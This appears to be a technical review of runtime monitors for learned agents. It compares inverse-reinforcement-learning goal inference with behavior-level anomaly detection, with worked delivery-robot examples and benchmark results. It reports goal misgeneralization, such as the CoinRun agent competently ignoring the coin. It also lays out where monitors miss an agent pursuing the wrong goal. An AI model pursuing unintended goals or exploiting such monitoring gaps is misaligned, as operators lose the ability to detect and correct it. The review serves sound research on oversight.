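# Monitoring learned agents: inferring their goals or flagging unusual behavior

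## What a monitor of a learned agent compares

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a trained agent, such as a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software, while it works and raises an alarm when something departs from normal. The agent learned its behavior through training, so nobody can tell from its code what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers also rarely have a good collection of failures to learn from. Staging failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings, and the range of possible failures is too wide to label in advance, according to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025). Most designers therefore collect examples of normal operation, build a model of them, and measure how far new behavior differs from it.

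Monitors of learned agents work in two main ways. Some infer the agent's goal and flag behavior that the goal does not explain. Others flag unusual states, actions or internal values without modeling a goal.

### States, actions and trajectories

A delivery robot, for example, reaches the same junction on every trip and turns either left to depot A or right to depot B. The state is the situation in which the robot acts, in this case being at the junction. The action is what it does there, turning left or right. A transition is one step, made up of a state, an action, and the state that follows. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. A left turn nearly always leads to depot A, but the robot might slide on a wet floor and end up somewhere else.

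The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). For the robot at the junction, a single number describes the policy, the probability of turning left. A reward function assigns each state and action a reward, which is a number that measures how good that step was. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train such agents, adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. Together, the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards are called a Markov decision process.

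A trajectory is the step-by-step record of a run. Real trajectories contain much more than a list of left and right turns. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for monitors, uses a simulated moon lander. The lander's state consists of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of turn, and two for whether each leg touches the ground. At each step it can fire one of three engines or none, and a run lasts up to 500 steps. A monitor generally has access to the states and actions, but often not to the reward. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) counts the need for a reward signal among the unrealistic assumptions of earlier methods.

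### From a score to an alarm

Designers fit the monitor and set its threshold using calibration data, the trajectories that the operators consider normal. For each new step or whole trajectory, the monitor computes an anomaly score, which increases with the evidence of an anomaly. It raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. An alarm during normal behavior is a false alarm. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm.

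A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. Römer and colleagues set theirs with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses scores from past successful runs to compute a threshold that a new successful run will exceed with at most a chosen probability. This bounds the false alarm rate when new successful runs come from the same distribution as the past ones. The method uses no failed runs, so it doesn't bound how many failures the monitor will miss.

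Researchers grade monitors with a handful of measures:

- Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real anomaly.
- Recall is the share of real anomalies that set off an alarm.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
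- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between alarms and actual anomalies, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (guessing) to +1 (always right).

AUROC covers every possible threshold, while the other four need a fixed one, so AUROC can make a monitor look better than it would be in use. In the lander tests of Mittag and colleagues, the detector with the best average AUROC (0.874) took on average 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began. (A run without an alarm counted as 334.) Its threshold was the highest score in held-out normal data, and few anomalous scores reached it. A detector built on rolling statistics of the trajectory had a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) but needed only 49 steps.

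A different problem is that most alarms can be false when anomalies are rare. If one run in a thousand is anomalous and a monitor raises a false alarm on one normal run in a hundred, about ten alarms in eleven are false even if the monitor catches every anomaly. Precision, the fraction of alarms that are correct, reveals this, but recall and AUROC do not. The MCC is calculated from all four counts (correct alarms, false alarms, misses, and normal cases without an alarm). *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) argues that it should be the standard metric for yes-or-no classification.

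Figures from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers count different things. Mittag and colleagues score individual time steps, while Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, scores whole runs. An alarm at any moment of a failed run counts as a success for the monitor, and even one alarm in a successful run counts against it.

### Two ways to model normal behavior

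A behavior-level monitor flags unusual states, transitions, actions or activations (the internal values a neural network computes between input and output) without modeling the agent's goal. It could record how often the delivery robot turns left and right, for example, and flag a week with far more right turns than usual.

A goal-inference monitor explains an agent's behavior by a reward function or a target and flags behavior that does not fit. The usual tool is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which estimates the reward function that an observed agent appears to maximize. To their knowledge, Oh and Iyengar (2019) were the first to use IRL for this purpose. In *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they treat a low reward under the learned function as a warning sign, because it means that the preferences the agent has shown so far do not account for the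 new observation. For the delivery robot, such a monitor might infer that depot A is the target and flag trips to depot B.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) treats normality as a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), and an anomaly as any x for which p⁺(x) falls below a threshold. A convenient score is −log p⁺(x), which rises as x becomes less probable. A behavior-level monitor tests whether new data fit this distribution, which its designers estimate more or less directly from the calibration data. Which anomalies it can detect depends on what they choose as x. A monitor that scores one turn at a time would miss the robot making thirty right turns in a row, which is unusual even though each turn may be ordinary.

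A goal-inference monitor also produces a score for x, but it assumes that the agent has a reward function and tends to choose actions that earn more reward. This limits the possible distributions over trajectories to those that some reward function could generate. When the assumption is right, this restriction is very useful because a goal also applies in situations missing from the calibration data. For example, if the usual road to depot A is closed and the robot takes a detour, the goal still explains the new route. But the assumption would be wrong if training had left the robot with a fixed tendency to turn left on a certain share of trips and no preference between the depots. IRL would still return a reward function for that robot, and it is not obvious what that function would describe.

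Behavior-level monitors also make assumptions, though weaker ones. Normal data must occupy a fairly compact region of the space of possible data, or nothing would stand out. The data used to build the monitor must also be mostly normal. Ruff and colleagues describe a machine that had begun to degrade unnoticed while engineers were collecting data from it. A monitor built from that data would treat the fault as normal.

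### Four things that can change

An alarm does not identify its own cause, and at least four quite different causes are possible.

The sensors can change while the world stays the same, as when dust on a camera lens distorts what the robot observes. The environment's dynamics can also change, so that the same command has a different result, for example because the robot carries a heavier load or the floor is wet. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in only the observations a sensory anomaly and a change in the transition probabilities a semantic anomaly. For most purposes, a broken actuator counts as a change in the dynamics. In one of the lander faults, the policy keeps issuing sensible commands while the craft repeats a single engine action, so the log of commands no longer predicts where the lander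 goes.

The remaining two causes concern the agent. Its competence can break down in an unfamiliar situation, or it can act competently toward something other than what its designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separates the two using CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. If the agent had died or got stuck on the way, that would have been a failure of competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022)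 adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability.

The distinction affects what the operators should do after an alarm. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents. Fixing one failure can also worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. A better model would probably make the agent more competent, but if its learned notion of reward is wrong, it would also plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

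The trajectory alone often doesn't show why an agent behaved as it did. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a small drone that normally takes a certain action with probability 0.1 but, after a fault in its navigation system, takes it with probability 0.9 everywhere. From outside, this looks like a new preference. A run of right turns by the delivery robot could likewise come from a camera that misreads the signs, a wheel that drags to one side, a lost ability to take the left-hand corner, or a policy that now favors depot B. A log that records only the depot reached can't distinguish these four causes.

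Benchmarks cover these causes unevenly. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) create anomalies by running a policy in its normal environment and, at a random moment, switching to one with corrupted observations or changed physics. Mittag and colleagues also keep one frozen policy throughout. A good result on such a test is much stronger evidence that a monitor detects broken sensors and altered dynamics than that it would detect a change in what the agent pursues.

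### Unusual, harmful and unintended

Unusual behavior need not be harmful. A policy can often handle a scene it has never encountered, but a monitor for unfamiliar observations will still raise an alarm. The monitor from Römer and colleagues therefore predicts a failure only when a series of unfamiliar observations occurs together with persistently high uncertainty in the policy's actions. Improbability alone does not show whether behavior is harmful. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a dog and a rare breed of cat are both improbable under the distribution of cats, and essentially the same methods detect both.

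Harmful behavior can also look normal on the measure the monitor uses. Agia describes robots that stall or drift away from the task while their policy produces steady outputs. His check for erratic behavior cannot detect these failures, so he adds a separate monitor of task progress.

"Normal" can mean what the agent has done in the past or what its operators intend it to do. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) uses past behavior as the reference, defining anomalies as deviations from the nominal execution of the policy. A rulebook would instead use intended behavior. Many robot monitors fall in between. For example, Agia et al. and Römer et al. both calibrate only on successful runs, so their reference is past behavior filtered by a human judgment of success.

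Inferring a goal leaves the ambiguity unresolved. IRL estimates a goal from the agent's past behavior, and that goal may not be the one its designers intended. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the end" explain the agent's behavior equally well. Once the coin moves, a monitor might flag the coin's unusual position, but the agent's run to the right still matches its past behavior.

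Suppose the operators want the delivery robot to take every parcel to depot A, but it has taken some to depot B since its first day. Comparing the robot with its past behavior would show nothing unusual about the trips to depot B, even though they are all errors given what the operators intend. If the operators later redirect all deliveries to depot B and the robot complies, its behavior will be correct but will differ from its past behavior.

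## Monitors that infer the agent's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behavior. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), classical IRL needs a set of trajectories, a complete description of the states and actions, and the transition probabilities. It also needs an assumption about how the agent chooses actions, because a reward function alone doesn't determine how often the agent will choose suboptimal actions. The maximum-entropy model is the usual choice.

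### From trajectories to a reward function

Most IRL methods describe each step with a few numbers, called features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For a taxi driver, the features might be miles of motorway, miles of local road and the number of left turns. Adding up each feature along a trajectory τ gives a list of totals, f(τ). The trajectory's total reward is w·f(τ), where w is the list of weights, so learning the reward means finding w.

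Many choices of w fit any record. If all weights are zero, for instance, every trajectory is equally good and nothing the agent does contradicts them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by looking at all the probability distributions over trajectories whose average features match the record, and picking the most random one. The resulting model has no preferences beyond those needed to match the record. In an environment without chance events it has the form

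P(τ | w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

The partition function Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(τ′)) over every trajectory τ′ the agent could have taken, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72.

The best weights are those that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The logarithm of P(τ | w) is w·f(τ) − ln Z(w). Differentiating the first term gives the features of the trajectory, and differentiating ln Z(w) gives the average features under the model. The gradient is therefore very simple:

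gradient = average features in the record − average features under the model

If the recorded drivers make fewer left turns on average than the model predicts, the gradient for left turns is negative and their weight goes down. Fitting ends when the two averages agree.

A model of the delivery robot needs only one feature, which is 1 if a trip ends at depot A and 0 if it ends at depot B. Suppose the robot normally chooses A with probability 0.9. With w = 0, the model predicts A on half the trips, so the gradient is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and w rises. It stops rising when e^w / (e^w + 1) = 0.9, which happens at w = ln 9 = 2.20. The inferred reward is therefore 2.20 higher for A than for B. Only this difference matters, because adding 5 to the reward of both depots would not change any probability.

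The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so computing Z(w) by listing them is infeasible for long runs. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backward from the end. Each state starts with a value of 1. At each earlier step, an action's value is exp(reward of the current state) times the average value of the states it leads to, and a state's value is the sum of its actions' values. The probability that the agent takes an action is the action's value divided by its state's value. A forward pass from the starting state then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the average features under the model.

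They tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They learned weights for 22 features from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. The predicted routes matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The average log probability of a withheld route was −6.85, compared with −7.91 for a model that treats each turn as a separate choice.

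A monitor can use the negative of this log probability, measured in nats, as its anomaly score. An event of probability 1/e scores one nat, and the scores of independent events add up. An ordinary taxi trip scores nearly 7 nats, but the taxi results don't show how well a threshold set from such trips would work. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. That is sensible for predicting routes, but a monitor would have to score trips like these.

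For stochastic environments, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the expression above by the probability of each transition that occurred, so the score also depends on chance. If the robot makes its usual left turn but slides on a wet floor, its trajectory becomes improbable. A designer who wants to score only the robot's choices can leave out the transition probabilities and sum −ln π(a|s) over the steps.

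### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Maximum-entropy IRL returns a single reward function, even when it has little data. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assign a probability to every possible reward function. They start with the probabilities before any observation, called the prior, and multiply each one by the likelihood of the agent's actions under that reward function. In their model, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(α Q*(s,a)). Q*(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher α means more confidence in the agent's ability to choose well.

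The prior encodes knowledge about the task. When most states probably have a reward near zero, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated there. For a planning task with a few goal states, they suggest one that favors very low and very high rewards. The posterior distribution is too complicated to calculate, so they sample from it with a random walk through the space of reward functions. Most steps leave the optimal policy unchanged, so the program rarely has to recompute it.

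Using a distribution over rewards makes a monitor more cautious when calibration data are scarce. Suppose that, before the first trip, every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for the robot's probability of choosing A. The robot then makes ten calibration trips, nine of them to A. Later it makes ten more trips, four to A and six to B. The surprisal of this new record, which is the negative log of its probability averaged over the rewards that remain plausible, is 9.60 nats. With a hundred calibration trips, ninety of them to A, the surprisal of the same record is 13.00 nats. It approaches 14.24 nats as the calibration data grow in the same ratio and the uncertainty disappears.

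Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood also differs from the maximum-entropy one in a way that affects the anomaly score. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two places, where two of the routes share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third, for a score of 1.10 nats. A model that treats each choice separately splits the probability at the first fork, so the route on its own gets one half (0.69 nats) and the other two get one quarter each (1.39 nats). A monitor based on separate choices would therefore give two of the routes double the anomaly score of the third only because of the road layout.

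### Freezing the reward learned from normal data

The most direct way to turn an inferred goal into an alarm is to learn a reward function from calibration data, keep it fixed, and flag new behavior that has a low reward or a low likelihood under it. Oh and Iyengar's detector flags behavior with a low reward.

Under the robot's frozen reward, a trip to A costs −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats and a trip to B costs −ln 0.1 = 2.303. Ten normal trips cost 3.25 nats on average. Ten trips with four to A and six to B cost

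4 × 0.105 + 6 × 2.303 = 14.24 nats

A normal robot would send six or more of ten parcels to B only about once in 6,800 batches, so an alarm is clearly justified. But IRL contributed nothing to it, because in a single situation that repeats, the inferred reward is just the observed frequency in another form. A behavior-level monitor that only counted turns would also put the probability of A at 0.9 and get the same 14.24 nats.

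The goal model becomes useful when the situation changes. Suppose a closed road forces a long detour on the way to A, and the monitor has learned from other routes that the robot treats a detour of this length as a loss of 2.0 units of reward. A's advantage shrinks from 2.20 to 0.20, so the predicted probability of choosing A falls to 0.55. Four trips to A and six to B now have a surprisal of 7.18 nats, close to the 6.88 that the model predicts for ten trips on that day, so the monitor raises no alarm. The turn counter still gives 14.24 and raises an alarm, although the robot is responding to the closed road as its past behavior would suggest.

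Arora and Doshi argue more generally that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function often carries over. Whether the reward function carries over depends on its features. A monitor that had never observed how the robot weighs distance could not have predicted its response to the detour.

The closed road also shows that a trip can have a low reward without being unlikely. While the robot's options stay the same, reward and likelihood are interchangeable as scores, because the negative log-likelihood of ten trips equals 10 × ln Z(w) minus their total reward. For the changed record, this is 23.03 − 8.79 = 14.24. When the road closes, even the better of the two options has a low reward. A trip to A now earns 0.20 instead of 2.20, so an alarm based on reward could fire for a robot that is doing as well as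 it can. The likelihood accounts for the available options, because Z(w) falls when their rewards fall. Likelihood is therefore usually the better score for monitoring the agent rather than its surroundings.

### Trying every goal in a library

A monitor can also use several candidate goals instead of a single reference goal. Its designers list the goals that an agent might plausibly have, and the monitor measures how well each one explains a trajectory. It raises an alarm when none of them explains the trajectory well.

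Dee and Hogg (2004), in *Detecting inexplicable behaviour*, built such a monitor for surveillance video of people and vehicles in a car park and of people in a foyer. Earlier systems had learned which paths were typical. Dee and Hogg thought these systems depended too much on a particular layout, since a car park's layout changes whenever someone parks. They wanted their monitor to treat a path nobody had taken before as unremarkable if it led sensibly to a destination.

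Their library consists of the exits from the scene. They estimated the car park's exits using the start and end points of 200 trajectories. They had too few recordings of the foyer to do the same, so they marked its exits by hand. They also drew the obstacles in both scenes by hand.

People have to walk around obstacles, so a straight line to an exit would be a poor model of their behavior. Dee and Hogg therefore add sub-goals, which are visible spots just past the edge of an obstacle, from which hidden parts of the scene come into view. The program searches for these within one radian (57 degrees) on either side of a person's direction of travel. It then repeats the search from each spot it finds, so it can recognize that someone is heading for an exit around two corners.

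In every frame of the video, each exit has one of five relations to the person: visible and roughly ahead, visible in another direction, reachable around one corner, reachable around two, or out of reach. Someone walking to an exit should progress from two corners to one corner to a clear view ahead, and these changes add no penalty. A change that suggests movement away from the exit does add a penalty, for example when an exit that was straight ahead disappears behind an obstacle. The program replaces each relation with the most common one in a window of five frames, to keep small errors in the direction of travel from adding penalties.

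The exit with the lowest total cost best explains the trajectory. The anomaly score, C, is that cost divided by the trajectory's length in frames, so that long walks don't score higher merely for being long.

Dee and Hogg compared C with the judgments of volunteers, who imagined being a security guard and rated from 1 to 5 how interesting each person's or vehicle's behavior was. Seven volunteers rated 269 trajectories from the car park, and twelve rated 23 from the foyer. The rank correlation between C and the average human rating was 0.35 for the car park and 0.639 for the foyer. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the trajectories in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated.)

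The car park is the more realistic test, because nearly all its trajectories came from ordinary people arriving at work and actors performed only six. In the foyer everyone was an actor, with tasks that ranged from crossing the room to fighting and slumping to the floor, so much more of the behavior was unusual. A correlation of 0.35 with 269 trajectories is very unlikely to be chance, but it is too weak for C to replace a guard. Most volunteers' ratings matched each other better than they matched C, although C followed the average rating more closely than one volunteer's ratings did. The experiment also doesn't show whether inferring goals helped, because Dee and Hogg didn't run a monitor of typical paths on the same videos.

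C did not always match the volunteers' judgments. Some vehicles that parked in a roundabout way had a high C, but the volunteers were divided about them. An ambulance had a low C because it drove normally, yet some volunteers found it interesting simply because it was an ambulance. People who parked in rarely used spaces also had a low C, and the volunteers were divided about them too. A monitor of typical locations might well have flagged the rare parking spaces, but C does not depend on how common a destination is.

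If the library of goals contains both depots, a direct trip to B by the delivery robot is fully explained and gets an anomaly score of zero, even if the operators want every parcel at A. A monitor with such a library detects aimless behavior much better than competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Scoring several trips together helps a little. If the library holds two fixed preferences, one with a probability of 0.9 for A and one with 0.9 for B, a record of four trips to A and six to B scores 14.24 nats under the first and 9.84 under the second. Even the lower score is far above the normal 3.25, because neither preference is likely to produce such a mixture. But a robot that sent nine of ten parcels to B would look entirely normal.

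Clumsy behavior causes the opposite error. An agent that goes the wrong way, notices and turns back may still have a clear goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan only a limited number of steps ahead, carry out the partial plan and then plan again. Its program keeps several guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extends the plans as it observes new actions, and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted those actions. In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors but uses its first key too early and gets stuck, and the program still infers the correct goal. On many test problems, the program identified goals accurately, often with orders of magnitude less computation than Bayesian IRL.

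Such a program outputs the probability of each goal relative to the others, and these probabilities always add up to one. Even if every goal in the library explains a trajectory badly, the best of them may still come out at 99%. To serve as a monitor, the program has to score the probability of the behavior itself, averaged over the goals, before rescaling it. If the agent model allows more kinds of mistakes, fewer trajectories will look inexplicable, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

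Designers can also learn how strongly each goal attracts an agent instead of writing the costs by hand. Hung, Xie and colleagues do this for ships near busy ports in *Intention-based Behavioral Anomaly Detection*. They treat each ship's destination as a hidden variable and learn how strongly destinations attract ships and obstructions repel them. A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around mostly normal data and flags ships that fall outside it. They describe the results only as promising.

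### Refitting the reward on recent behavior

The last way to get an alarm is to infer the reward again from a recent window of behavior and flag a large change. For the robot's ten recent trips, the refitted probability of A is 0.4, and the record costs

−4 × ln 0.4 − 6 × ln 0.6 = 6.73 nats

This is 7.51 nats less than under the frozen reward, so the record is about 1,800 times more probable under the refitted model. The inferred gap between the depots changes from +2.20 to ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the inferred preference reverses.

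The operators can be confident that the robot's old preference for A has weakened, but not that it now prefers B, because a robot with no preference would send six or more of ten parcels to B 38% of the time. A longer window would settle whether it prefers B but would also delay detection.

A refitted model never does worse than the frozen one on the window it was fitted to, so some improvement is likely even when nothing has changed. The monitor therefore needs a threshold for the improvement. With a threshold of 5 nats, the robot's monitor would raise an alarm at five or more trips to B, which a normal robot makes in about one window in 600. As with the frozen reward, a monitor that just recounted the turns would raise the same alarms.

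Refitting can be fast enough to run alongside the agent, at least in small environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) reports an average of 9 milliseconds per trajectory segment in a simple snake game whose reward changes over time. Instead of using separate windows, a monitor can adjust its estimate a little after every observation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps the size of these adjustments constant. If they shrank over time, as they do in many learning algorithms, late observations would barely move the estimate, and the monitor would take a long time to detect a sudden change in the reward.

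Very short windows are a problem, though, because if the reward may change at every step, any behavior can be explained perfectly by assuming that the agent wanted exactly what it did at each moment. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that when the reward can change over time, the usual ambiguity of IRL can arise at every time step. It therefore looks for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. A monitor needs a similar preference, or it will report goal changes that are only noise.

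### Finding the moment of change

Without choosing features or a formula for the reward, economists can test whether an agent's preferences have changed. They call the quantity an agent maximizes its utility, and they check whether any utility function could explain a set of choices.

Suppose a shopper buys two packets of tea on a day when tea costs twice as much as coffee, and two packets of coffee on a day when coffee costs twice as much as tea. On each day the other day's purchase would have been cheaper, so the first choice suggests that the shopper prefers the tea and the second that the shopper prefers the coffee. No fixed utility function in which more is better can explain both. By Afriat's theorem, if a shopper's choices contain no contradiction of this type, some utility function fits them. A computer can check this by looking for a solution to a set of inequalities. *Adversarial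 Radar Inference* (2020) proposes the same test for deciding whether a radar system maximizes a utility. The test yields a set of suitable functions, not a single one.

*Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (Aprem and Krishnamurthy, 2016) extends the theorem to an agent whose utility changes once, at an unknown time. The agent maximizes v(x) before the change and v(x) + α·x afterward, where x is the bundle it chooses and α measures how much more it values each item after the change. With noisy data, no candidate time will satisfy the inequalities exactly, so the method computes the smallest correction that would make them hold for each candidate. It then estimates the time of the change as the candidate that needs the smallest correction.

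In 1,000 simulations, Aprem and Krishnamurthy's method detected changes about as well as CUSUM, a standard detector that adds up evidence for a change over time. CUSUM had a large advantage because they gave it the utility functions from before and after the change, while their own method had neither.

The method was also applied to a 2005 online game in which players traded imaginary stocks in technologies according to how often people searched for them. No single utility function explained the prices of the WiFi and WiMAX stocks from April 1 to 29, though one did explain the prices from April 1 to 17. A model that allowed one change in the utility function fitted the whole period, with the change on April 18 and a higher value for WiMAX afterward. Intel had just announced a WiMAX chip. The result is neat, but it covers one event in one market, and the analysis has to treat search counts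 as if they were prices.

The method has further limitations for learned agents. It needs choices made under something like a budget, with prices that vary enough to expose a contradiction, and a robot that faces the same junction every day doesn't provide such choices. It also uses the whole record after the fact, whereas a runtime monitor has only the data collected so far. Finally, a failed test doesn't distinguish an agent whose utility changed from one that never had a utility.

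### Agents that switch goals as a matter of course

A change in the inferred reward isn't always an anomaly. When a robot arm reaches for an object, grasps it and carries it away, a monitor that refits the reward on short windows could raise an alarm at every transition. One remedy is to learn a set of normal rewards. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How divide the observations into groups and find a simple reward for each, rather than one complicated reward for all of them. Switching IRL also models when the agent moves from one reward to another.

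*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) assumes that every step follows one of K reward functions. A small neural network with a memory of earlier steps estimates how likely each reward is to be active. PRISM multiplies each estimate by the probability of the observed action under that reward, then rescales the products to sum to one. It then refits each reward, giving most weight to the steps that probably belong to it, retrains the network on the same probabilities, and repeats the cycle.

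Suppose one reward makes the delivery robot choose A with probability 0.9, another makes it choose B with probability 0.9, and the network gives them weights of 95% and 5%. After a single trip to B, the probability that the B reward was active on that trip rises from 5% to 32%, which is some evidence of a change of goal but not enough to conclude that there was one.

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM in a small grid world where an agent becomes more likely to abandon its goal each time it hits a barrier. PRISM recovered both goals, and its estimates followed the hidden count of collisions. They then used recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a labyrinth of 127 locations for seven hours. With three rewards, PRISM found behavior matching a search for water, a return to the entrance and general exploration. Its log-likelihood on withheld data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL,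 an earlier method that uses only a short, fixed stretch of history. In recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control, PRISM separated approaching, grasping, carrying and idling without any labels.

This order, including the number of goals that PRISM reports, comes partly from the researchers' choices. The fit to the mouse data kept improving as they allowed more rewards, but they settled on three, partly because the labyrinth has two obvious attractions and partly because the gains level off from four on. For the mice, they also penalized rapid switching, which favors long, tidy phases.

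A monitor built on such a model could flag steps that none of the normal rewards explains. It could also flag a familiar reward that becomes active at the wrong time, such as when a robot arm returns to grasping while it is already carrying something. Sheng and colleagues did not test PRISM for this purpose. PRISM works on complete recordings, so developers would have to fit the network and the rewards in advance and then freeze them. It also needs a list of states with known or estimated transition probabilities, which is available for few real robots.

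## Monitors that flag unusual states, transitions and actions

Behavior-level monitors differ mainly in whether they measure the state alone, a transition, an action, or a summary of many steps. Each choice makes some changes easy to detect and hides others.

### Unfamiliar states

State-based monitors estimate how densely normal runs fill each region of the state space. Kernel density estimation puts a small smooth bump K, of width h, on each of the n recorded states xᵢ and adds the bumps up:

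p̂(x) = (1 / (n·h^d)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here d is the number of variables in the state. The anomaly score is −log p̂(x), so a state far from every recorded one scores high. The estimate p̂ gets worse as d grows, because the recorded states are spread over a much larger space.

Mahalanobis distance is cheaper. It keeps only the average μ of the recorded states and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the variables vary and how they move together:

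score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose the delivery robot's speed and motor current normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. When both are one standard deviation above average, the score is 1.05. When the speed is one standard deviation above average and the motor current is one below, the score is 20, although neither reading is unusual on its own. A robot that moves fast on little current might be sliding down a ramp.

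This distance treats normal data as a single cluster around its average. For a robot that splits its time evenly between two depots, the point halfway between them gets the lowest anomaly score, even if the robot has never been there. Kernel density estimation avoids this mistake. A third option is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each state and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score, but some autoencoders also reconstruct unfamiliar states well.

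All three methods assume that the policy will keep visiting roughly the states it visited during calibration, so they miss any change in behavior that involves only familiar states. For example, a robot that starts sending six in ten parcels to depot B still passes only through places it visited during calibration. The methods also give a high anomaly score to a sensible detour along a new road.

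### Transitions that a model fails to predict

A dynamics model is a network trained on the calibration data to predict the next state from the current state and action. In the lander tests, Mittag and colleagues train several such networks, draw several possible next states ŝ′ from each, and compare them with the actual next state s′:

score = smallest ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² among all the predictions

Using the smallest error among the predictions makes the monitor less likely to flag random variation. If the robot occasionally slid on wet floors during calibration, some predictions will include a slide, so a later slide will get a low anomaly score.

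The model receives the action as an input, so the score doesn't depend on how likely the policy was to choose that action. When the delivery robot turns right at the junction, the model correctly predicts that it will reach depot B, so the robot could take every parcel there without raising the score. This monitor assumes only that the policy stays among states and actions for which the model is accurate, so it works well for testing the environment's dynamics but poorly for testing the agent's preferences.

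The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, by contrast, leaves out the action and predicts each observation from earlier observations alone, so its predictions also depend on what the policy usually does. Its score is the average distance between its predictions and the actual observation. At the junction, nine predictions in ten would put the robot at depot A, so a trip to B would score nine times as high as a trip to A. Without the action, however, the score no longer distinguishes a change in the agent from a change in its surroundings.

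Ensemble disagreement uses a group of M dynamics models trained on different samples of the calibration data. The score is the variance of their predictions around the average prediction s̄′:

score = (1/M) · Σ ‖ŝ′ₘ − s̄′‖²

The models tend to disagree more where they had less data. But the disagreement score doesn't use the actual next state. If the floor at a familiar junction becomes slippery, all the models make the same wrong prediction and the score stays low. It rises only once the robot has slid somewhere unfamiliar.

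### Windows and running totals

In some anomalies, every individual step is ordinary. To detect them, a monitor can summarize the last L steps with statistics such as the average, variance, slope and autocorrelation (how strongly each value depends on earlier ones) and score how unusual this summary is.

In the simplest test by Nasvytis and colleagues (2024), the agent observes only random noise. Partway through, each value begins to depend on the one before, while the strength of the noise stays the same. A dynamics-model detector had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing, while their own detector, DEXTER, had 0.89. DEXTER computes statistics over ten steps and counts the random cuts needed to separate them from normal ones. Fewer cuts mean the statistics are more unusual.

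DEXTER did worse than the dynamics-model detector on large, sudden faults. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, DEXTER scored 0.75 and the dynamics-model detector 0.66 when the noise in the actions was mild. With severe noise, DEXTER scored 0.55 and the dynamics-model detector 0.98. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

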